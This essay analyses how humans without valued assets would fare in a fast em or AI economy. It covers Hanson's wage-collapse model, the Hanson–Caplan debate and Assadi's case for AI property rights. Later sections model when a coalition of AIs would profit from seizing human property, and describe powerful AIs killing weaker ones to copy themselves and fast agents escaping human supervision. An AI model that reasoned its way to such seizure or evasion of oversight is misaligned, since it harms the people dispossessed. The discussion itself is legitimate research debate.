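# Would humans without valued assets be left alone or dispossessed in a fast AI economy?

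## How a fast machine economy would work, and which humans it would not pay

A brain emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human mind. Nobody has built one. To do so, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the em would talk, learn and work much as the scanned person did. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been working out since 1994 what would happen if ems became cheap. He concludes that the result would be a fast economy in which ems do all the paid work and output doubles in weeks or months, compared with about fifteen years in the present world economy.

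Humans in that economy earn no wages. Some own shares in it and grow rich. Others own a piece of remote land, or nothing except their ability to work, and no one in the fast economy has a commercial reason to pay them. People disagree about whether these humans would be left in peace, fed or stripped of what they have, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the economy is supposed to run.

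### Copying and the fall of wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First* ("upload" was his earlier word for an em), illustrates how copying could lower wages with an em who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of them. She has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, she can agree even when the copy begins life in debt for its own hardware. She therefore keeps agreeing to more copies, and they compete for legal work until the wage falls to her minimum.

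Even if most ems refused such offers, wages would still fall as long as a few accepted and those few were too many to collude. Lenders would have a strong incentive to find them. The wage for contract law then falls to the lowest figure that any competent em lawyer will take, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one em. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs even though the world now has more lawyers. Human labour can't expand this way because people take two decades to raise and train. A copied em can start work at once, so the supply of labour grows as fast as factories can make hardware.

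In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson later described the resulting wage as the sum of three terms: the cost of renting and running the hardware for one mind, the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. The training term is nearly zero in any occupation with many copies. For example, training that costs as much as ten years of hardware adds almost nothing to the wage when a million copies split the cost.

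In *The Age of Em*, his full account of the scenario, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. This would happen once about a thousand scanned humans had yielded ems that compete for jobs, and about a thousand useful adjustments to those minds were available. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Hanson points out that copying makes the most gifted ems as plentiful as any others, so the premium for being clever mostly disappears and firms hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they would today.

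This is a subsistence wage for a program, the least it needs to keep running. Humans need food, housing and medicine, and Hanson expects em wages to fall far below what those cost. He accepts that a minimum wage would work locally, but says that jurisdictions with one would lose business to those without, and that employers would have a growing incentive to run hidden copies. Global limits on copying could stop the fall in wages altogether, but would require very intrusive surveillance. His wage forecast therefore depends on light regulation, which he says he assumes partly because it is easier to analyse.

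### Why wages rise before they fall

Anyone who looks at the last two centuries will object that machines have raised wages. Hanson's 1998 growth paper accounts for this with the same equations that predict the later fall. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard model of output:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K every other kind of capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Labour is L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace a human. In a competitive market, each unit of labour earns what one more unit would add to output, which in this equation is αY/L.

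While machines of type U cost too much to be worth building, the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per worker. Ordinary computers raise output and therefore wages. Once computer prices fall far enough, investors buy both U and M until a unit of either earns the same return. From then on, the wage must equal the return on a computer, which is proportional to the computer's price if the interest rate is steady. If computer prices halve every two years, so does the wage, for humans and machines alike.

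Growth speeds up at the same moment. Hanson conservatively assumes exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, with the human population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, technology by 1 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years. Without U, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years. With U, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months. The whole difference arises because, with U, labour's exponent of 0.25 multiplies the rapid fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population.

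In a more realistic version, Hanson spreads work over a continuum of jobs, ranked by how large the human advantage is. Machines take the jobs where it is smallest, humans keep the rest, and each job done well makes the others more valuable. Human wages keep rising as long as plenty of jobs remain for humans, but machines can take over jobs quickly. If the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the scale as in the job a quarter of the way up, machines can go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years, given rapid growth in output over the same period. Because the model predicts rising wages in the early phase, they are not evidence against a later phase in which few jobs remain for humans.

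Two qualifications matter for people without property. Customers may want some services only from humans, perhaps for the status of having a real person wait on them. If such work keeps even a 5 per cent share of output, human wages rise along with the world economy and the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27. So the collapse in wages depends partly on the tastes of the people and ems who own capital. The other qualification concerns averages. Income per human can climb steeply while wages collapse, provided humans as a group hold on to a constant fraction of all capital. The model does not specify which humans hold it. (Nor does it treat land separately, though a fixed supply of land could push wages down further as workers multiply.)

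### From eighteen months to one month

The 1998 model does not produce the monthly doubling for which Hanson is known. That figure has two other supports. One is historical: the world economy grew far faster after the move from foraging to farming, and faster again after the move to industry. In a 2008 article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson asked what a third jump of the same kind would look like. The passage, as Econlib (2008) reproduced it, has growth speeding up between 60 and 250 times, so that output would double "in somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing fifteen years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months.)

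His other support is an argument about factories, made most plainly in his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Human workers multiply much more slowly, and capital is of little use without workers, so today's economy has to grow mainly through innovation. Once factories also produce the workers, this bottleneck disappears. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = AK, which economists call an AK model, and an economy that reinvests a steady share of its output grows exponentially, as fast as its factories can copy themselves.

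The factory argument is stronger than the historical one, which extrapolates from two events. But it also relies on an optimistic view of how quickly a whole economy, including its mines and power stations, can duplicate itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which considers AI and robots but no ems, says physical labour might ultimately double in days or weeks. For robots built with current physical technology, it gives a tentative doubling time of about a year, and it notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. A month is best treated as one guess within a wide range. The fall in wages does not depend on doubling that fast, because wages already collapse in the model where the economy doubles every 18 months.

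Present growth is far below any of these rates. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* puts growth in global income per adult at 1.1 per cent a year since 1980. At that pace, income takes more than sixty years to double.

### Speed and cities

An em is a digital mind that can run faster or slower than a human brain. Over a very wide range, the cost of its hardware rises in proportion to its speed. Hanson estimates that the typical working em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, it experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year and almost three years in one calendar day.

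The figure of 1,000 times human speed comes from the length of a career. Hanson expects minds to grow rigid with experience, so an em has perhaps a subjective century of useful work before it must retire. Ems would like to finish that career before economic change makes their skills obsolete. If the economy doubles every month, an em running at 1,000 times human speed gets about 83 subjective years in each doubling, roughly a working life. The economy would grow this fast because workers could be manufactured. Hanson lists as a myth the idea that faster minds would themselves make it grow much faster.

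Fast minds have to live close together. A signal delay too short for a human to notice can be an awkward pause for an em, and ems running at the typical speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of one another. They therefore crowd into a few tall, very dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume. According to *Variations*, the book's chapter on changes during the em era, typical speeds may fall slightly as the cities spread and signals take longer to cross them.

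Moving goods takes far longer than moving signals. A shipment that spends one day on the road feels years late to the em who ordered it, so ems make things locally and have almost no interest in space travel. Much of the planet might therefore be worth nothing to them. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He also thinks the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar before something else replaces it. "A while" could therefore be that short for humans, though the typical em would experience a millennium or more in that time.

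### What changes if the minds are trained AI systems

Hanson chose ems because he thought ordinary AI research was progressing very slowly. He told io9 that at the pace he saw, machines would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. Progress since then has made that estimate hard to defend, and the digital minds of a fast economy now look more likely to be trained AI systems than scanned brains. Much of his model still applies if trained AI systems replace ems.

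Copying carries over to AI that is not a brain scan, since a trained system is a file. The wage argument also carries over, because the 1998 paper never required the machines to be scans. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches the same conclusion for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human work. Its argument rests on diminishing returns: if the number of workers grows much faster than everything they work with, each extra worker adds less. It also notes that a wage below subsistence need not mean starvation, because people can live on dividends, welfare or charity. High speed carries over in principle, as any software can run faster on faster hardware. Hanson's figure of 1,000 does not, because he derived it from the way human-like minds go stale.

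Em psychology does not carry over to trained AI systems. The em lawyer would not make copies of herself for less than a certain wage, and that minimum helped to set the market wage. A trained system need not have such a minimum, and it may not be paid at all, in which case the income from its work goes to its owner. Ems would also remember having been human and descend from people with families and friends, while a trained system has no human original to be grateful to. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, if not respect, and suggests that their charity might take the form of offering humans the chance to become ems.

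It is unclear whether this is bad news for humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that humans will stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs are "psychologically robot-like", and that such AIs will not expropriate their creators. Hanson said in the MIT IDE interview that ems are dangerous competitors because they are so similar to people, since an em that beats humans at some jobs probably beats them at nearly all. Machines very different from humans might be better at many jobs and worse at many others. Humans could then earn wages for longer, though not necessarily once the machines are better at almost everything.

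### Three groups of humans

Humans as a group start from a strong position. According to Hanson's chapter on humans, they originally owned everything from which the em economy arose, and they could go on owning real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. But individual humans would enter the fast economy owning very different amounts.

Some people own assets in the fast economy, such as stock in the firms that make the hardware, loans to ems, patents the ems use, or land under their cities. These people live on the income from their property. A holding that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would be worth about a thousand times as much after ten months, so even a small stake might be enough to live on.

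Others have only unvalued holdings, things for which the fast economy would pay almost nothing. Examples are a herder's grazing land far from any em city, or a remote shore that a family fishes by custom, with no deed. These holdings may still feed them. They do not need to sell anything to the fast economy so long as it respects their claim, meaning their recognised right, by title or custom, to hold and use what they live on.

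The remaining group owns nothing. It includes tenants in ordinary cities who live from one pay packet to the next. Their labour is also an unvalued holding, but if nobody buys it, they cannot use it to feed themselves, because they have no land to farm. They might work for richer humans, who could value human servants as status symbols. In an earlier remark reported in IEET's *Next Big Thing*, Hanson said that owners of shares in the firms that make the machines would get very rich, while people whose only income was their labour could die.

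The groups without shares could be very large. The poorer half of the world's population holds 2 per cent of global wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab, and the richest tenth holds three quarters. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the poorer half's average wealth at about €6,500 a person. That sum covers every kind of wealth, so their company shares must be worth less. The middle is not clearly catching up either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a study by the bank UBS found median wealth had fallen in most of the 56 markets the bank tracks, even as average wealth rose sharply.

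### Four possible outcomes

Once the fast economy is running, the herder is left alone if nobody interferes with her land and she goes on living from it. Others don't have to be generous; they only have to be indifferent or respect her claim. This outcome is close to what Hanson hopes for when he compares future humans with today's retirees. The tenant can't be left alone in this sense because he has no property to live from.

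The tenant needs support, meaning a regular transfer of income or goods from a government, richer humans or the digital minds themselves. Hanson's 1994 essay included one version, a tax on uploads and their copies, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose out.

A person is priced out when prices or taxes rise so far above her income that she can no longer afford to live, even though nobody has violated anyone's property rights. The tenant's rent might rise above what any human can pay. The herder might face a land tax that applies equally to every owner but that only owners with income from the fast economy can afford.

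Expropriation means taking property without the owner's free consent or full payment. Armed robots could do it, and so could a statute that cancels customary grazing rights or forces the herder to sell at a price she would never have accepted. Taxes can make expropriation hard to distinguish from pricing out, because a legislature that wanted the herder's land could lawfully raise the general land tax until she sold.

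## The view that humans would live on as retirees

Hanson forecasts a comfortable retirement for humans who own part of the fast economy. They would live far from the em cities and spend their investment income. In a TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he said that humans would have to retire at once and for good. He hopes they would then be about as safe as pensioners are now.

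Hanson says little else about humans' lives in *The Age of Em*. Bryan Caplan complained in his Econlib review that a neutral author would have given humans half the book. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that very little happens to humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short.

### What humans would retire on

Humans would gain from each doubling of the em economy because they originally owned everything it grows from. Hanson expects humans' share of all wealth to fall while their total wealth grows fast. Both can happen if humans spend part of their returns. Suppose humans start out owning the whole economy, which doubles every month, but spend enough that their holdings grow by only 90 per cent a month. After a year they would own 54 per cent of the economy, and their wealth would have multiplied about 2,200 times.

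Caplan thinks "marginalized", Hanson's word for these humans, is wrong. He writes in the Econlib review that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Hanson accepts that humans could own most of the em world for a while and so direct how it spends its spare resources. He says he chose the word because audiences kept complaining that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action.

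Humans would also have most of the planet to themselves for as long as ems stayed in their few cities. According to the book's *Introduction*, ems enjoy visiting nature but prefer virtual nature, which is cheaper to visit and suffers less damage. In the TED talk, Hanson added that ems would fight most of their wars in cyberspace. A remote village would then be away from the fighting, but a cyberattack could still destroy ownership records.

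### Why workers would leave them alone

Hanson points out that workers today rarely kill retirees or take their property, even though retirees as a group are rich, have stopped producing and can't defend themselves, which makes them look easy to rob. He gives two reasons, one about institutions and one about social ties.

Retirees keep their savings in the same banks as everyone else and rely on the same courts. If a government cancelled the shares of everyone over seventy, it would break the rules that also protect the shares of forty-year-olds, who would wonder whether they were next. Ems would need these rules too. All the copies of one human form what Hanson calls a clan, and clans raise money together and buy shares in the firms that employ their members. A clan that helped take away humans' shares would weaken the rules that protect its own.

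Workers also know many retirees personally, as parents, neighbours or former colleagues. Similarly, some of the parents and friends an em remembers might still be alive.

In the passage that Econlib reproduces, Hanson writes that ems may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans if they rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans do, or closely connected ones, and if they keep many direct social ties to ordinary humans. Neither condition is guaranteed, and he recommends mixing em and human institutions as one policy.

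Workers today expect to retire, which gives them a selfish reason to keep pensions safe, but no em expects to become human. Hanson concedes this, but says that retired ems would be vulnerable in ways similar to humans. An em that is past work can retire by slowing from 1,000 times human speed to ordinary human speed, which cuts its running costs by a factor of 1,000. It can then live for as long as em society stays stable, but a collapse or revolution could kill it. Working ems therefore have some reason to want slow property owners to be safe. This helps humans only if ems see an attack on humans as a threat to slow ems. They might instead write a rule that protects retired ems but not humans.

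Retirees today can also vote, and many do. Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. If votes were weighted this way and there were as many humans as typical ems, humans would cast about 0.1 per cent of the vote, so their safety would depend almost entirely on what the ems wanted.

In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes presenting his comparison to about seventy retirees at his university's institute for lifelong learning. They readily saw the likeness, but many believed that only empathy stops younger people from killing them and taking their things, or stops Americans from doing the same to Mexicans. Hanson thinks this overlooks the economic reasons for respecting property.

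### Law before values

Hanson had set out the general principle years before the book, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), also on Overcoming Bias. He reports that when he asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like to see, most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop on advanced AI mostly agreed instead that robots must have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed what matters most.

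He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to live near people they already liked, in a place with cheap goods, demand for their skills and little risk of robbery or violence. They would not look for a nation of short and sickly people or choose by reading surveys of national values. If they were moving to retire, they would have the same criteria except for demand for their skills.

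Hanson argues that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, humans are like someone choosing where to retire. They have few skills to sell, so they mostly need robots to respect their property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

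Hanson allows some exceptions. Citizens of a democracy might reasonably worry that many immigrants would vote to overturn the law under which the citizens prosper, or that very unhappy immigrants would revolt. Both worries apply to some degree in the em era, because ems would soon outnumber humans and earn barely enough to keep running, although Hanson expects most of them to be glad to exist.

One reader of the post replied that engineers who could build robots to obey the law could presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence. A LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, agrees with Hanson that trading partners need not enjoy the same things, but argues that an AI that wanted humans to do well would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. The difference is greatest for people like the tenant, who have nothing to trade and no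 property for the law to protect.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson doubts the feasibility of an ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, an AI that provably keeps benign values and passes them to every system it builds. Hanson thinks that even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls on later generations. He would prefer older generations to pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, under contracts that courts enforce, and he says history offers many successful models. Such contracts may well be easier to arrange, but they favour people who have something to pay with.

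### Who would be comfortable, and for how long

Suppose a woman has $10,000 in a broad fund of shares whose value tracks the fast economy, and her neighbour owns a remote cottage worth $100,000. If the economy doubles every month, her shares grow by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096 in a year, to almost $41 million. No em wants the cottage, and it is still worth $100,000, so she could now buy more than 400 like it.

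The neighbour gains nothing from the boom, but she is no poorer in absolute terms. If she can feed herself from her garden and nobody taxes or takes the cottage, she lives as she did before.

The shareholder ends the year with $41 million only if she spends nothing. If she needs $2,000 a month, prices stay constant, and she sells shares at the end of each month to pay her bills, she still finishes with almost $33 million. A man with the same bills who starts with $1,500 in the same fund runs out of money in two months. His shares are worth $3,000 at the end of the first month, and he sells $2,000 worth to pay his bills. The remaining $1,000 doubles by the end of the second month, and he spends all of it. Anyone who starts with more than $2,000, a single month's living costs, becomes rich, while anyone who starts with less runs out.

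People would need far more in shares if growth were slower. If the economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's 1998 model, the shares gain about 3.9 per cent a month, and a holding of about $51,000 can pay out $2,000 a month indefinitely. Someone who can live on $200 a month would need about $5,100 in shares, which is not far below the €6,500 that the average person in the poorer half of humanity owns. Anyone who doubts that the economy would double every month should therefore be less confident that tiny holdings would be enough.

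Hanson himself says the comfort he describes is an average over people with very different prospects. He told his TED audience that humans would get rich collectively, but that most people today own little besides their ability to work. Unless they acquire assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement beforehand, he said, "they may starve". In the MIT IDE interview he warned that the change, once it came, could take as little as five years, and advised people to prepare without waiting for clear signs of it.

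In *Life after work*, Mechanize makes much the same forecast for an economy automated by AI. The company works on automating jobs, so it has a commercial interest in the optimistic answer. It argues that most families own some retirement savings or real estate, and that even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. Real estate is a doubtful example, since a house where no AI firm wants to build may behave like the cottage. Mechanize also calculates that if US tax revenue grew in proportion to its forecast, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year. That public support would depend on a vote. Like Hanson, the company accepts that people with negligible capital might starve.

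Hanson promises very little, even to humans who own assets. He calls retirement "a reasonable hope", and when Caplan attacked the passage as false comfort, Hanson replied that offering a reasonable hope is quite different from telling readers not to worry. He wrote that he had made clear he could say little about what follows the em era, which may last only a year or two. In his TED talk, he said his listeners should worry more about that later period than about ems robbing them. A forecast limited to one or two years would cover at most 4 per cent of the next fifty years of a thirty-year-old's life.

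### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan also concludes that humans would live comfortably, but for different reasons. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he describes a conversation in which he and Hanson almost completely agreed. In the scenario he describes, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans live far above subsistence because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan calls this "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth makes people richer in the long run, and Thomas Malthus, who argued that it keeps them poor.

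Hanson and Caplan disagree about why humans would stay rich. Hanson relies on ems to respect human property, whereas Caplan expects humans to choose the ems and command them. In a later blog post, Caplan argues that most people would not regard ems as human and that the courts would follow public opinion. At the start, he says, humans would decide which brains to copy and in what circumstances the copies woke up. With no moral or legal barrier, self-interested humans could enslave the ems.

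In Caplan's view, employers today have one selfish reason not to enslave skilled workers: they can't tell how much a worker could achieve. Copying would solve that problem, because an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, threaten them with death, see what they accomplished, and punish every other copy that fell short. Owners would also select people with docile personalities for scanning, much as farmers breed docile animals, so they would have little reason to fear a revolt as the economy grew. Caplan believes ems would not be conscious, and on that assumption he calls this a great outcome, with humans "fabulously rich and safe". If ems were as human as Hanson says, Caplan would expect them to expropriate humans, because em generations would pass so fast that even a small risk in each would soon add up in human time.

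Hanson finds it implausible that ems would be extremely docile. His reply to the review says that workers' hours and submission to their employers have varied a great deal. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they were still recognisably like workers today. Ems might be somewhat more submissive than those men and still behave like people. He also says that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work and do not motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, who are his best guide to ems. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb.

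The dispute continued in *Caplan Debate Status*, where Hanson argues that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come either from volunteers who expected decent treatment or from people someone had killed. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same list of errors, and attributed half of those to Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots.

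Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, argued that a human owner who checked on his workers once a day would see them only about once every three years of their experience. The fastest em managers might do millennia of work between inspections. McCluskey expects a firm under close human control to lose to one whose managers could use their own judgement, or to a start-up owned by ems. Hanson made a related point when he asked a reader of the Econlib review how much control stockholders really have over public companies.

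This is a serious problem for Caplan's claim that humans would be in charge. Humans could still be rich without supervising anyone, as passive shareholders are today. But then they would depend on fast managers to keep honouring their shares, which is the position Hanson started from.

### If the workers are AIs

The social-ties reason covers fairly few humans, even for ems. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of between a few hundred and a thousand humans. If a thousand copied humans had 150 friends and relatives each, direct ties would reach at most 150,000 people. A herder who knew none of the originals would have to rely on a more general gratitude towards humans. Hanson also lists whether they remember the human era among the things that would divide ems, so some would have no memory of it.

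Trained AI systems would have none either. They might form ties with the people they serve, or their makers might train them to care about humans in general, but human safety would then depend on the AIs' values, which Hanson hoped to avoid. They also might not expect to retire, so they may have no equivalent of the fellow feeling between slow ems and humans.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post sympathetic to Hanson, points out that the safety of the elderly is poor evidence of how well law would protect people without social ties, because compassion protects the elderly too. The post proposes looking at people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. They often suffer terribly, but its author suspects that most fare much better than they would with no law at all, while admitting to not having studied the matter closely. If so,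 owners might keep a good deal of protection without affection, though less than pensioners have now.

The same post warns against any sharp line between humans and machines, because it makes it easier for one side to organise against the other. A reader of *Retiring Humans* had the same worry, and observed that no existing society has so obvious a boundary. Trade and friendship between humans and machines would blur the line, as would a wide range of beings that are part human and part machine, while separate laws for humans and AIs would sharpen it.

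The law currently separates humans from AIs, which cannot make contracts, hold property or bring lawsuits. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs these rights, which corporations already have. Without them, they argue, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. Meeting Hanson's condition that humans and AIs share institutions would therefore take deliberate legal change, whereas he could imagine ems inheriting many of those institutions from the humans they used to be.

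Caplan's approach looks more workable for AIs than for ems. A developer can train an AI directly for obedience, without needing a human volunteer to scan, so Hanson's appeal to how human workers behave is much weaker. McCluskey's point about supervision still applies to any system that works much faster than its owner can check. And a perfectly obedient system would obey its owner, who need not share anything with humans without valued assets.

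## The view that AIs would protect human property to protect their own

Hanson expects ems to leave humans' savings alone partly because seizing them would frighten other owners. Guive Assadi bases his whole argument in *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026) on that fear, but unlike Hanson, he doesn't need the workers to resemble humans or remember them. He argues that AIs that own property would come to rely on the rules that protect human owners, and would not rob humans because doing so would make those rules less reliable. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he shares the company's commercial interest in optimistic answers.

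The AIs Assadi has in mind are more advanced than current ones and have goals that persist from one situation to the next. They could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts, and hold land, shares and bonds. Humans would no longer own AIs, but they could own the companies that make them, as well as land, data centres and other businesses. Assadi allows that human labour might be worth nothing, in which case humans would be rentiers, living on income from property rather than wages.

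### Why nobody takes Alaska

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, and share it out. The law forbids it, but 49 states could amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and Alaska would lose any war that followed. He accepts that other Americans don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the larger reason is that a seizure would destroy everyone else's confidence in their own property.

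Owners in Oregon would worry that their state was next. Even if nobody seized property in Oregon, people there would find less to buy, because other Americans would work and invest less. A restaurant owner who sees a real chance of losing the restaurant tomorrow might not clean the floors today. Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Soviet policy of mass seizure under which production collapsed.

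Assadi offers the Alaska example as a thought experiment, not as evidence. It also fits explanations other than his. Alaskans are fellow citizens who vote in the same elections as people in Oregon and have relatives and customers in other states. Humans in an AI economy might have none of these ties.

Assadi thinks property would be safe without them, because he sees secure property as a focal point in a coordination game. In such a game, each player does best by fitting in with what the others do, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. A focal point is the option each player expects the others to choose. If owners expect one another to respect property, they can work and invest without having to like each other or trade directly. Robbing someone who lives off assets upsets this expectation just as robbing a worker does, so Assadi concludes that respect for property also protects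 humans whose labour is worthless.

Assadi argues that caring about property doesn't depend on having human instincts. He points out that hunter-gatherers have very little property. Bands expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and if he refuses, the others mock him, then shun him and may eventually murder him. Secure private fortunes came with large, complex societies. He infers that they solve a problem of living in such societies, which AIs with quite alien goals would also face. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would rebel only if it expected to end up with more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk of losing.

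### When taking would pay

Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule about who may own things. He gives no figures, but an inequality makes the condition clearer. A coalition of AIs that cares only about its own wealth takes human property if

H > C + d · A

H is the value of what humans own. C is the direct cost of taking it, including any fighting and damage. A is the value of what the coalition already owns, and d is the fraction of A that it expects to lose because property has become less secure.

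Suppose the world's wealth is 100, humans own half of it, and the coalition includes every AI and owns the other half. Seizing the human half costs a tenth of its value, so C is 5. Each AI thinks the seizure would add one percentage point to its own chance of losing everything, so d is 1 per cent and the AIs' combined expected loss is 0.5. They would gain 50 at a cost of 5.5, so they seize the human half. They would be deterred only if their expected loss were more than 45, which is 90 per cent of their own wealth.

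If humans instead own 1 per cent, the same assumptions mean that the AIs would gain 1, bear a direct cost of 0.1 and expect to lose 0.99 from weaker property rights. The total cost of 1.09 exceeds the gain, so they would leave humans alone. Humans are safer from this coalition when they own a smaller share. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than humans and invest the money. The dangerous period would come if AIs became able to seize human property at low cost while humans still owned a large part of the world.

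Growth makes a small human share even less tempting to seize. AIs that own half of everything would double their wealth by taking the other half, but in an economy that doubles every month, they could get the same result by waiting a month. If they already own 99 per cent, taking the rest is worth between ten and eleven hours of growth, so a seizure that interrupted growth for half a day would leave them worse off. In Hanson's slower model, where the economy doubles every 18 months, the same 1 per cent is worth about eight days of growth. This comparison holds only for things the economy can make more of, which excludes land.

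For the herder's remote grazing land, H is close to zero, so even a tiny direct cost is enough to deter the AIs, without any worry about precedent. Assadi's argument therefore adds almost nothing to the herder's safety while the land is worthless. It might not add much if the land became valuable either, because an AI that owned registered shares could watch a government abolish customary grazing rights without fearing for its shares, and d would then be close to zero too.

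A smaller coalition would have less to lose. If humans own 1 per cent of everything and the AIs that want to rob them own only 5 per cent, the robbery would pay unless those AIs expected to lose more than 18 per cent of their own wealth. The remaining AIs, which own 94 per cent in this example, would have good reason to stop the robbery, and Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another. AIs with no property would rob humans whenever the gain exceeded the direct cost, which is why he wants AIs to have property.

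### Could AIs exclude only the unproductive?

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI risk podcast AXRP, questioned Assadi in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, published in February 2026. Filan agreed that property rights are useful among agents who have work to do. But he said that if humans produced nothing, AIs could exclude them and keep property rights for everyone who contributes, and an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to feel threatened.

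Assadi answered that useful AIs will not stay useful. Suppose an AI earns wages for some years and saves them. Better AIs then replace it, and like the humans before it, it owns things but produces nothing. If it had helped establish that others may rob the useless, it would now lose its own savings. An AI that foresaw this would want the humans' property to stay safe.

This reply requires AI progress to continue after human labour has lost its value. Filan thought that plausible, but he could also imagine progress ending once designers had got all they could out of each atom. Assadi answered that demand might keep changing even then. For example, an AI perfectly suited to making one fashionable toy could lose its work when children wanted a different one. He admitted this was speculative.

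AIs might also avoid becoming obsolete by being upgraded. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan suspected that AIs would be much easier to improve, because engineers can inspect an AI's internal workings and design it for later changes, whereas nobody designed the human brain. If he is right, an AI could expect to remain useful long after humans no longer were, and it would have less reason to identify with them.

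Assadi had a second answer for AIs that never become obsolete. Filan imagined a workforce of 60 per cent these AIs and 40 per cent weaker ones, with humans doing no work. Assadi said that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages to cover the risk of being robbed next. The strongest AIs could perhaps survive a strike, but it might still cost them more than they had taken from the humans.

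Filan replied that the strongest AIs might kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed hardware. This makes conquest more tempting for them than taking Alaska would be for Americans, who could not use the land to copy themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers before the stronger AIs could take them. He added that an economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple repetitive work, in which case the victors would have to replace the ones they had killed. Both thought it was unclear how well AIs could protect valuable computers from sabotage.

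### Could AIs exclude all humans?

Because any AI may become obsolete, AIs have a reason to reject a rule that dispossesses unproductive owners. They have much less reason to reject one that dispossesses only humans, since an AI will not become a human and could support that rule without putting its own retirement savings at risk.

Assadi considers the possibility that AIs would reserve property for themselves. He points out that there are many natural ways to divide the world into groups, most of which never lead to war. If AIs work alongside humans in mixed organisations, he sees no special reason for them to unite as AIs. He thinks denying them rights would give them a reason to unite, and cites slave revolts in which the rebels massacred free people indiscriminately.

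These points make an alliance of all AIs against all humans less likely, but they don't show that its members would feel unsafe. AIs would feel unsafe only if they worried that the excluded group would grow, perhaps to include older AIs or AIs that worked closely with humans. Assadi invokes Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime once it began to target members of his own congregation. An AI that drew the same lesson would oppose excluding humans from the start, but Niemöller did not see the danger until it reached people close to him.

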